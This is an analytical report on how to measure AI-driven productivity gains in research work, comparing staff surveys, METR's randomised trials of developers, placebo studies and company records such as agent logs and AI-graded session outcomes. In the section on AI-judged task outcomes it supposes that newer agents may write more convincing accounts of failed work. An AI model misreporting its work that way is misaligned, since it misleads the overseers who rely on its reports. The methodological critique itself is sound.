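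In Anthropic's staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*, estimated productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%. The median gain was 100% (a 2x uplift), and the mean was 152% (about 2.5x). METR puts the number of respondents at fewer than 20, as in the survey for Claude Opus 4.5. With so few respondents, the single answer of 700% contributes at least 37 percentage points to the mean.

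For Claude Mythos Preview, METR describes a poll of 130 people on Slack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says the answers varied widely and gives the figure of about 4 as their geometric mean. Anthropic's later *When AI builds itself* calls it the median respondent's estimate. Both descriptions can be correct, since the median and the geometric mean are equal when answers are spread evenly, in ratio terms, above and below the middle. The ordinary mean of such answers would have been higher than 4.

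| Anthropic survey | People | Reported productivity compared with no AI | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5 times | "On average" |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Fewer than 20 | 2 times, or about 2.5 times | Median, or mean |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 | About 4 times | Geometric mean, later called a median |

The models certainly improved during the eight months in which the table's figure went from 1.5 to 4, but the sample and the kind of average also changed, and Anthropic has not shown that the wording of the question stayed the same. To measure the rise, Anthropic would have needed to ask the same people an identical question each time.

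Anthropic based its overall judgement of Mythos Preview mainly on its staff's daily experience, rather than on the poll. In their experience, the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly summarised its case by comparing the model's research ability with that of its human engineers and by checking whether capabilities were on the expected trend. It added that METR's external testing was consistent with its assessment. These comparisons avoid the problems of self-reported uplift, but they do not measure time saved, and a model can be much less capable than a human engineer and still save engineers a great deal of time.

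### Checking answers against one another

METR gave each response penalty points for signs of poor quality and removed the 10 of 359 that had more than five. Respondents earned points for saying, for instance, that AI speeds up their work but lowers its value, that their working time adds up to 150% or more, or that they had used AI agents for longer than they had used AI language models at all. About a third of respondents received no points, and the most common problem by far was an impossible division of working time. Most of METR's main results held when it varied the cut-off, although the median for speed could shift.

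The filter is lenient. Suppose someone answers that, without AI, last month's work would have taken them 20 months, two copies of themselves could have replaced them, and they would have produced half the value. The first answer implies an uplift of 20, while the other two imply 2. This person gets four points under METR's rules, so the filter keeps their answers.

Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. If a respondent doubles the true figure in every answer, the answers still agree and pass the check. Respondents can also guess that the surveyor will compare their answers and adjust them to match. A failed check is a good reason to discard a response, but a passed one should add only a little confidence. METR says much the same about its own checks.

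### Checking answers against the world

METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff know how badly developers misjudged their speed in its earlier trial, and that this makes their own estimates more accurate. But the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may differ from other people's or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

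If the staff give lower estimates because they are better calibrated, everyone else's answers are probably too high, but if the staff simply do different work, the gap is not evidence about other people's accuracy. The survey alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. One could tell a random half of respondents about the earlier trial before they answer, to measure how much that knowledge alone lowers estimates. Finding out whether the lower estimates are more accurate would still require measuring actual work.

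METR next looked closely at seven people who had claimed a value uplift of 10 or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others' claims because their descriptions of what AI had done did not match its own sense of what agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It could not judge the remaining two.

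This check is useful and easy to repeat. It doesn't show that the whole survey is inflated, because METR picked the seven for their extreme claims, and seven answers out of 349 hardly affect a median. METR didn't review the lowest answers in the same way, and some of those people may have underrated their gains. METR also acknowledges that its reading of the descriptions left much room for bias.

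Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only positive claims, which biases the exercise.

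Follow-up conversations can lower survey answers too. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one respondent thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around the model. Anthropic did not discuss the question with the respondents, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model. In a survey this small, even a short interview with each person who gives a striking answer would be worthwhile.

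Another possible check is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. The median participant in METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. METR considers this weak evidence for the reported gains, although few people would pay so much for a tool that did nothing. It had no salary data, so it asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate each person's pay from their employer and location. Answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their estimated wage. More fundamentally, when an employee becomes twice as productive, most of the benefit goes to the employer, so the employee's offer is a poor guide to the value of the work.

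METR suggests asking employers what they would pay, and asking about other tools as well. If people would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar software, the figure for AI means very little. It would also be better to make the offer real by taking AI away for a month from some of those who accept payment to lose it, because people answer more carefully when their choice might take effect.

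Finally, records can set an upper limit on some claims. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimated that the tool reduced the time they spent on tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their true uplift and expects the effect on productivity to be substantially lower. If someone reports a larger uplift on their whole job than their transcripts show on assisted tasks, the discrepancy needs explaining.

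### Why surveys are still worth running

Surveys are still useful despite their faults, because they can fill gaps left by the alternatives. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI ability, tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and their scores are hard to convert into an effect on someone's work. Randomised trials are expensive, and METR expects them to become more so, because the extra effort of doing a task without AI grows as AI improves. Trials also miss some of the people and tasks that matter most. In METR's later trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and a survey can still cover those tasks.

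Surveys can also cover models that outsiders cannot use. When Anthropic published its figure for Mythos Preview, the model was available only to the company and selected partners, so nobody else could have run a large trial of it. Greenblatt sharply criticizes that figure, but he considers a careful survey of employees, managers and leaders one of the best current ways to assess uplift inside AI companies. He also asks companies to admit when a survey was low-effort.

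Repeating the same questions can reveal changes in uplift even if the reported level is wrong. If people always overstate their uplift by half, a rise from 1.5 to 3 in their answers still reflects a true doubling, from 1 to 2. This works only while the error stays constant, and publicity about AI could easily change it. METR wants to survey the same participants again, partly to compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report at that time. People may also forecast more carefully if they know someone will check.

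It is also hard to say how much surveys overstate gains. Surveys have generally given higher estimates than experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when AI was considerably better. METR knows of only one study that used both methods to measure the same quantity in the same people, its own early-2025 trial. The 40-percentage-point gap in that trial came from 16 developers using much older tools, so subtracting it from every later survey would be unjustified.

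METR mainly advises companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their research to define the quantity carefully and to ask about value instead of speed. It would also shorten the questionnaire, because many of its respondents got tired.

METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more value AI lets their colleagues produce. These people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI pays off, and METR thinks they might give more grounded and less biased answers than people judging themselves. A manager can compare a team's output this quarter with its earlier output, although a manager who argued for the AI budget has a reason to see a good return on it. Greenblatt would seek out employees who understand the different kinds of uplift in detail, even if that makes the sample unrepresentative. That makes sense for estimating the effect on a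 whole company, which most employees cannot see. The people who did the work are still better placed to estimate time saved on individual tasks, preferably within days of finishing them.

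## Measuring the speed-up with a randomised trial

In a randomised trial, people do a randomly chosen share of their tasks without AI, so nobody has to guess how long work takes without it. A single laboratory could follow this procedure, but getting people to stick to it is more difficult, and has become harder as AI has improved.

### How to run a trial

Participants first list the tasks they plan to do, in enough detail that someone else could tell when each one is finished. They must do this before anyone knows which tasks will be assigned AI help, because AI can change how people divide up their work. A programmer with an AI assistant might deliver one change in three pieces, which would triple the count of finished pieces without increasing the amount of work done.

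If the instructions for this list tell people to include the tasks they would have done without AI, the trial measures the speed-up on old tasks. If the instructions tell them to include the tasks they plan to do now that they have AI, it measures the speed-up on new tasks.

Participants then estimate how long each task will take without AI. These estimates are often wrong, but they separate long tasks from short ones, so the analyst can correct for the imbalance if more of the harder tasks were assigned to AI by chance. Participants can also estimate the time with AI, which takes almost no extra effort and lets the analyst later compare their beliefs with the measured effect.

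A coin toss then decides whether AI is allowed, either for each task or for each person. If it is tossed for each task, everyone does some work with AI and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If it is tossed for each person, they have AI for all their tasks or none. This is easier to enforce but needs more data, because one person's task times tend to be similar. With *m* tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between their times, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent tasks. If 16 people do 15 tasks each and ρ is 0.2, this factor is 3.8, so the 240 tasks give about as much precision as 63 independent ones.

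Participants should record their time in the same way with and without AI. The evaluation in *Dr. Claw* (2026) did not do this. Software logged the time of seven PhD researchers as they used a workspace for AI-assisted research, but the times for work without AI came from memory. Blind raters scored the results, which makes the quality comparison more credible but does not correct the difference in how time was measured.

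Someone who doesn't know which tasks used AI should grade the finished work, and timing should continue until the work is acceptable. If timing stops earlier, AI can look fast because a colleague does the repairs. Some losses don't show in the finished work. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median completeness of their work more than doubled, but their median score on technical questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%.

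Finally, the analyst compares the logarithms of the completion times. A few tasks usually take many times as long as the rest and can dominate an ordinary average. On a logarithmic scale, a cut from 20 hours to 10 counts the same as a cut from 20 minutes to 10, because both change the logarithm by ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The analyst averages the logarithms in each group, subtracts one average from the other and converts the difference into a percentage.

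### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, which METR ran between February and June 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

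The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens, sent each change through their project's usual review, and reported the hours they had spent before and after that review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

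The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% *longer* when AI was allowed than when it was not. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The 19% comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 246 tasks at once:

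log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time the task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. So β is the difference in log time between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without, given the same forecast, and exp(β) − 1 is the proportional change in time. A 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

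On simple averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. But by chance, the tasks assigned to AI were somewhat longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. The regression uses the forecasts to correct for this.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so it only just excludes zero. Becker and colleagues also calculated a somewhat wider interval that allows for chance in which developers took part. The wider interval is the better one for applying the result to other programmers.

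The same data can be used to estimate how large a trial needs to be. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs 16σ²/β² tasks in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, where σ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of log time. The interval above implies a σ of about 0.6. Detecting a 10% saving in time would therefore take around 520 tasks in each group, while detecting a 50% saving would take 12. A laboratory that believes AI makes it twice as fast could test this on about two dozen tasks, if the tasks are reasonably independent.

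### What the developers got wrong

The trial's task times were self-reported, but for tasks with usable screen recordings they gave a slowdown of 24%, close to the 25% measured from the recordings. The developers knew how long each task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition.

They also had some idea of where AI would help. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. This suggests that surveys may be more reliable for ranking tasks by how much AI helps than for measuring how large that help is.

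Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is that developers misjudged the AI's effect. Had they known it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, but they believed it was helping. Another is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The other three are that the projects were large and complex, the developers knew them extremely well, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere the AI could read it. For example, one developer mentioned a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving old data, information the model didn't have.

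The evidence went against several ways the slowdown could have been an artefact. Developers used AI in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and left it unused in about 16% of recordings where it was allowed. Both make the two groups more alike, which would normally reduce a measured effect rather than create one. The slowdown was still 21% among developers who finished all their assigned tasks.

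Ten explanations remain unclear. AI may have made the work easier instead of faster, since 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. The developers may also have lacked practice with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer reported more than 100 hours, and including that person's tasks brings the estimated speed-up for experienced users to roughly zero. With 16 participants, one correction can change a subgroup result this much, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single subgroup result.

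### How far the result generalises

Most of the likely explanations are also reasons to expect a different result in other settings. A biologist writing a short script in an unfamiliar programming language doesn't have to fit it into a million-line project, and doesn't have five years of experience with the code to give them an advantage over the AI. Becker and colleagues say that their result is compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

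Earlier trials had found gains. In three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, according to *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*. Becker and colleagues object that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because nobody fixed the tasks in advance. This criticism of the measure is fair, but those experiments covered far more people. Less experienced developers also gained most, so the two results can both be right.

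The trial also left out parts of the job, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, and its tasks were shorter than usual. People who relied heavily on AI may have been reluctant to join. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, so the 19% figure is very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The developers' misjudgement is of more lasting interest, because they had used AI on dozens of hours of their own work, with a log of every task, and still did not notice whether it had sped them up or slowed them down.

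### The follow-up and the tasks that never entered it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from more varied projects. The results, published in February 2026, covered more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% for returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so taken at face value neither result establishes a speed-up. METR still thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more than in early 2025, and that the trial understated how much.

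The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants left some tasks off their lists. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

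Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 70% on 30 of them and by 5% on the other 70. The true average saving is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5% = 24.5%.

If the developer withholds the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the trial finds a saving of 5%. Recruiting more developers like this one would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 5%. The error is larger if the withheld tasks are also the long ones. If each of the 30 would take three hours without AI, AI saves 66.5 hours out of 160, or 42%, but the trial still finds 5%.

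Even a trial that included all 100 one-hour tasks would give about 33%, not 24.5%, if it compared logarithms, because exp(0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.95) is 0.67. Comparing logarithms averages the proportional changes, while the 24.5% is the share of total hours saved. The two figures agree if AI changes the time for every task by the same proportion. When the effect varies this much, a trial should report both.

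We can't calculate the true saving from METR's figures because nobody knows what share of tasks developers withheld. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, and METR believes only a minority of tasks were affected. If new developers withheld 10% of their tasks and AI would have halved the time on those, their saving rises from 4% to 8.6%. If they withheld 40% and AI would have cut the time on those by 80%, it rises to 34.4%. A future trial could narrow this range by asking participants to log each task they withhold, along with the same two forecasts they give for other tasks.

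Some of the withheld tasks may also be Cadillac tasks, which add less value than the hours saved suggest. The withheld tasks that matter most for value are the ones developers would have done even without AI.

Timing had become unreliable as well. A developer who hands one task to an agent often works on another while it runs. If two tasks run side by side from nine to eleven and the developer logs two hours for each, the log totals four hours for two hours of work, and AI looks half as fast as it is. Where people run several agents at once, it makes more sense to fix a week's list of tasks and measure how long the whole list takes. Researchers must then randomise weeks or people rather than single tasks, because overlapping tasks can't be timed separately.

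### Trials on research tasks

In 2024, the Institute for Replication, which checks published social science, organised a trial on a part of research other than programming, reproducing other people's results. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 288 researchers in 103 teams. The organisers randomly formed teams of three from people who used the same statistical software, then randomly assigned each team to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT leading and people intervening as little as possible. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published article, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers already knew of errors in some of the articles but had not made them public, so they could see what the teams missed.

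Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results they attempted, and AI-assisted teams reproduced 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-led teams reproduced 37% and took longer. Teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams, which a study of speed alone would have missed. Participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did, so some may not have tried hard. More importantly, the trial ended in November 2024 and tested a chatbot, not an agent that can run code on the researcher's own machine and correct its mistakes.

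A newer trial of a similar task had a very different result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) randomised whether people had an AI agent while reproducing 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They took less than half as long with the agent. The papers and the people differed from those in the 2024 trial, so better AI may not explain the whole change. But the best agents working alone now score between 97% and 100% on the reproduction tasks that Nadgir and colleagues use to test them.

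The true speed-up in the trial was probably even larger. A fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit before the person finished, while every session with AI finished in time. Counting an unfinished session as three hours makes unaided work look faster than it was. Comparing medians avoids this, because the median session falls well inside the limit and doesn't depend on how long the slowest fifth would have taken.

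Reproduction suits a trial because it has a clear end point. For more open-ended work, evaluators often have to settle for an indirect outcome. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,020 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review), chose half at random, and emailed their authors AI-written feedback. Over the next month, the feedback raised the number of revised versions by 12.55%, or 5 per 1,000 papers from a base of about 40. This is good evidence that some scientists acted on the feedback, but it doesn't establish that their papers got better or that they worked faster. The other authors received no email, so part of the increase might have come from simply reminding people of their paper. Wang and colleagues considered sending the other authors an email without feedback, but feared that people would dismiss it as spam.

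The trial that most closely matches companies' claims gives randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code and tracks their output. It had no results when Anthropic last described it, in May 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) covers only an earlier survey of 1,260 researchers. In the six months before the survey, those who already used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic warns that early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, and the trial should be able to settle this.

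### What people expect from AI

A trial can hide from graders which work used AI, but it can rarely hide this from the people doing the work. In a drug trial, the control group can take an inert pill without knowing it, but someone given a placebo assistant would quickly notice that it didn't produce useful code. People may also try harder or feel faster just because they know they have AI.

Psychologists have measured this effect by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is none. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave people two sets of 40 word puzzles in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). For one set, the researchers said that an AI was watching through the webcam and adapting the difficulty to each person's stress. Participants expected to solve about 24 puzzles with this help and 21 without. They solved almost the same share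 of each set, 61.2% with the supposed help and 60.8% without. Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher with the imaginary AI.

Warnings did little to lower these expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, asked people to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and told about half of them that the AI had made earlier users worse at the task and more stressed. On average, participants still expected to do better with it. They responded slightly faster when they thought it was on, in 604 milliseconds instead of 611, but practice made a larger difference, of about 23 milliseconds from the first half of the session to the second. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a similar deception in a test of input devices raised expectations but changed neither measured nor self-rated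 performance.

Expectations sometimes inflate what people say about an AI, but they barely affected how fast people worked in these experiments. A 1% gain is far too small to explain a claimed twofold uplift. However, the tasks lasted seconds and left little room for choosing how hard to work. Over a week, someone who resents working without AI could easily slow down, which would exaggerate its benefit. Several developers in METR's 2025 trial said that taking part had led them to use AI where it did not help, which would have the opposite effect.

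Kosch and colleagues distinguish such placebo studies, which compare a sham with nothing, from placebo-*controlled* studies, which compare a real system with a sham. For research assistants, the nearest practical equivalent to a placebo-controlled study is to give the control group an older model behind the same interface, without telling participants which model they have. This measures the gain from the newer model rather than from AI as a whole, but that may be the more useful number for a company that has just released a model. If this is impossible too, evaluators can ask participants beforehand how much they expect AI to help, and check whether the measured benefit is confined to those with high expectations.

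### What to do when people refuse to work without AI

Several designs make refusals and withheld tasks less damaging. Each has its own cost.

*Randomising access by person* removes the reason to hide particular tasks, because each person's access is settled before they plan their week. METR lists this design among its options but notes that it makes the loss of participants worse, since keen users risk having no AI at all. It suits groups in which few people use the tool yet, such as the social scientists in Anthropic's survey, of whom 20% regularly used coding agents. Some people in the control group will still get hold of the tool, and some of those offered it won't use it. Suppose 80% of the people with access use an agent, 20% of the control group do too, and output is 12% higher in the group with access. If access affects output only through use, the gain for people who use an agent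 because they were given access is 12% / (0.8 − 0.2) = 20%. The analyst should report both the 12% and the 20%, and must not simply compare users with non-users, because that would bring back the selection effect that randomisation removed.

*Staggered introduction* works well for a company about to adopt a new tool. The company draws lots for the order in which teams receive it, and each month compares the teams that have it with those still waiting. Comparing within the same month matters because deadlines and AI models change. Nobody loses a tool they already rely on and everyone gets the new one eventually, so few people have cause to object. But the comparison ends when the last team gets access, which may be too soon to measure slow outcomes such as publications. It also measures only the gain over whatever AI the waiting teams already had.

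*Paying people to give up access* is the only one of these designs that measures the full effect of AI on people who already depend on it. Evaluators choose some weeks at random and pay participants to work without AI then. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. The cost rises with the benefit the trial measures. At $150 an hour, the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without. The people who accept may be those who would lose least by working without AI, so evaluators should make the offer to a random sample of users and publish how many refused. Someone who has not worked without AI for a year may also be out of practice, which Becker and colleagues note would make AI look more helpful than it is.

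*Fixed task sets* prevent participants from withholding tasks, because the evaluator chooses them. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, gave 50 designers and 50 product managers the same three changes to make to a social media app, and randomly assigned each person to work with or without Figma Make, an AI design tool. Moderators stopped a timer when the result matched a reference image. People with the tool took about 20% less time, and most of the gain went to the product managers. All four authors work for Figma, which sells the tool, but the design leaves little room for bias in the timing.

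The trial's main weakness is that Stewart and colleagues counted times only for completed tasks. On the hardest task, people with AI were 20 percentage points more likely to finish than people without it. Those who finished without AI were therefore probably more able than those who finished with it, so comparing the two groups' times would understate AI's benefit.

A fixed set of tasks also measures the speed-up only on those tasks, which an evaluator may have picked because they are short and easy to grade. One early study of coding assistants found a 56% gain on building a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that AI models have probably seen this task many times in training. A better set would be a random draw from the tasks a laboratory completed last year, redone by people who did not work on them the first time. If the laboratory was not yet using AI when it chose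 those tasks, AI did not influence who submitted them.

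## Checking a claim against records of work

Often nobody can run a trial, because the work is already finished or the company will not take AI away from anyone. An evaluator can still check the claim against records of the work. Records are more reliable than memory about what happened, but they don't show how the same work would have gone without AI. At best, the evaluator can use them to compare recent work done with AI to older work done without it, and much else has usually changed in between.

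Before opening the records, evaluators should write down what they expect to find if the claim is true. Suppose a team says that AI has made it four times as productive on its existing projects. If each person now finishes only 30% more projects than two years ago, the claim is doubtful unless the projects have become much larger. A fourfold increase would support the claim, although smaller projects or more computing power could also have caused it.

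| Record | What it counts | What else could have moved it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Hours that agents ran, or the cost of running them | Slower agents, or pressure from managers to use them | A failed run counts as much as a successful one |
| Merged code | Lines that people added to the shared codebase | Wordier code, or a change in who counts as a contributor | Twice as many lines may do the same job |
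| Experiments | Runs that researchers started | More computing power, or smaller experiments | One question split into ten runs counts ten times |
| Task outcomes | Share of delegated tasks in which agents succeeded | Easier tasks, or clearer instructions | Tasks that nobody trusts to an agent never enter the count |
| Help requests | Questions that staff put to colleagues | Better documentation, or fewer newcomers | People may have moved to private messages |

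### Agent logs, experiments and help requests

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday came from agent logs and includes the time of agents that other agents started. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The figure would double if the agents took twice as long over the same work, so it doesn't measure output, though Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output".

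By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If that was the most they would give up, they thought six people with agents were worth about ten without, a ratio of 1.7. This self-report has the usual weaknesses, but it suggests that staff value a day of agent time far less than a day of a colleague's time.

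The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than the number of hours. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August were at their highest since it began tracking them in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

If experiments per person doubled while computing power per person grew by 60%, then either the average experiment used a fifth less computing power or machines that used to stand idle are now busy. AI could well reduce idle time by helping people set up runs faster, but smaller experiments are not clearly an improvement. The computing cluster's records of job sizes and idle time would show which happened. An evaluator should also ask how many of the experiments changed a later decision.

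OpenAI's data on help requests are less well known but may be more persuasive. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Daily posts also fell in a main internal technical support channel, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. Probably nobody was trying to improve these numbers, and wasted agent runs do not raise them.

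We would expect this drop if agents now answer questions that colleagues used to answer. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had reported posts per researcher, separately for new and experienced staff, because newcomers probably ask the most. Even then, these figures would not measure how long researchers spend getting an answer from an agent.

### Task outcomes judged by an AI

Grading an agent session means estimating how long a person would have taken and deciding whether the agent succeeded. A company with many thousands of sessions cannot have people grade them all, so for its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels the sessions. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July across several ranges of task length.

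In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeed without human intervention. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to EconoTimes. These figures cannot form one series with the September figures, which also count successes that needed human help. Over half of the September successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks did. If half of the successes in that range still needed help in October, agents succeeded at 70% of the tasks with or without help, twice the published rate.

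The same distinction matters for the rates by type of work, which are 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the 25% as a 75% failure rate. But that 75% includes any agent that finished after a single correction, which may have saved its user most of a day.

A classifier can misjudge how long tasks take. If it overestimates every task's length by 50%, the tasks in its two-to-four-hour range actually take about 1 hour 20 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes and are probably easier.

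It can also get the outcome wrong. Suppose agents truly succeed at 30% of tasks, and the classifier recognises 95% of the successes but also accepts 20% of the failures. It will report a success rate of

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20% = 42.5%.

If these error rates stay constant, the reported trend is flatter than the true one, because each 10-point rise in true success adds only 7.5 points to the reported rate. But newer agents may write more convincing accounts of failed work, which could raise the reported rate without any improvement. The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of a few hundred sessions from each period, without seeing the classifier's grades, and to publish how often their grades disagree with the classifier's.

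For its September chart, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 were unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 40/70, or 57%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The unclear sessions are unlikely to be typical, because it is harder to confirm that an agent correctly diagnosed why a model performs poorly than to confirm that a program passes its tests. This rule therefore probably removes much of the open-ended research. A company should at least publish how many sessions it dropped.

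Anthropic's judge, which is also a Claude model, applies a stricter rule and accepts a session only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. If unclear cases count as failures, the success rate on the same 100 tasks is 40%. By this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's 46% does not show that Anthropic has the better agents.

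A third measure is the share of work that AI leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so errors in the weights or the ratings could change the figure.

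People also change what they delegate. Suppose agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing serving code. If monitoring grows from 10% to 39% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 46%, even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, and The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. The change could also have hidden some of the improvement, since OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

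An analyst can correct for the mix of work by calculating the success rate for each type and then averaging the October rates in the March proportions. Better still, the company could give its current agents the tasks that people delegated in March. Anthropic does something similar by testing how much faster each Claude model can make a small training program run. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The comparison between models is fair because the task is always the same, but Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

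Anthropic has also replayed old sessions to compare Claude's judgement with its researchers'. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the result depends heavily on which moments it selected. It would need a random sample to estimate how often Claude's advice would have helped.

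### Lines of code

Anthropic's most widely quoted record is its count of merged code. The company reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality.

Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 when agents began to work alone for longer. Because output had been flat for four years and rose just as these tools arrived, an unrelated cause seems unlikely.

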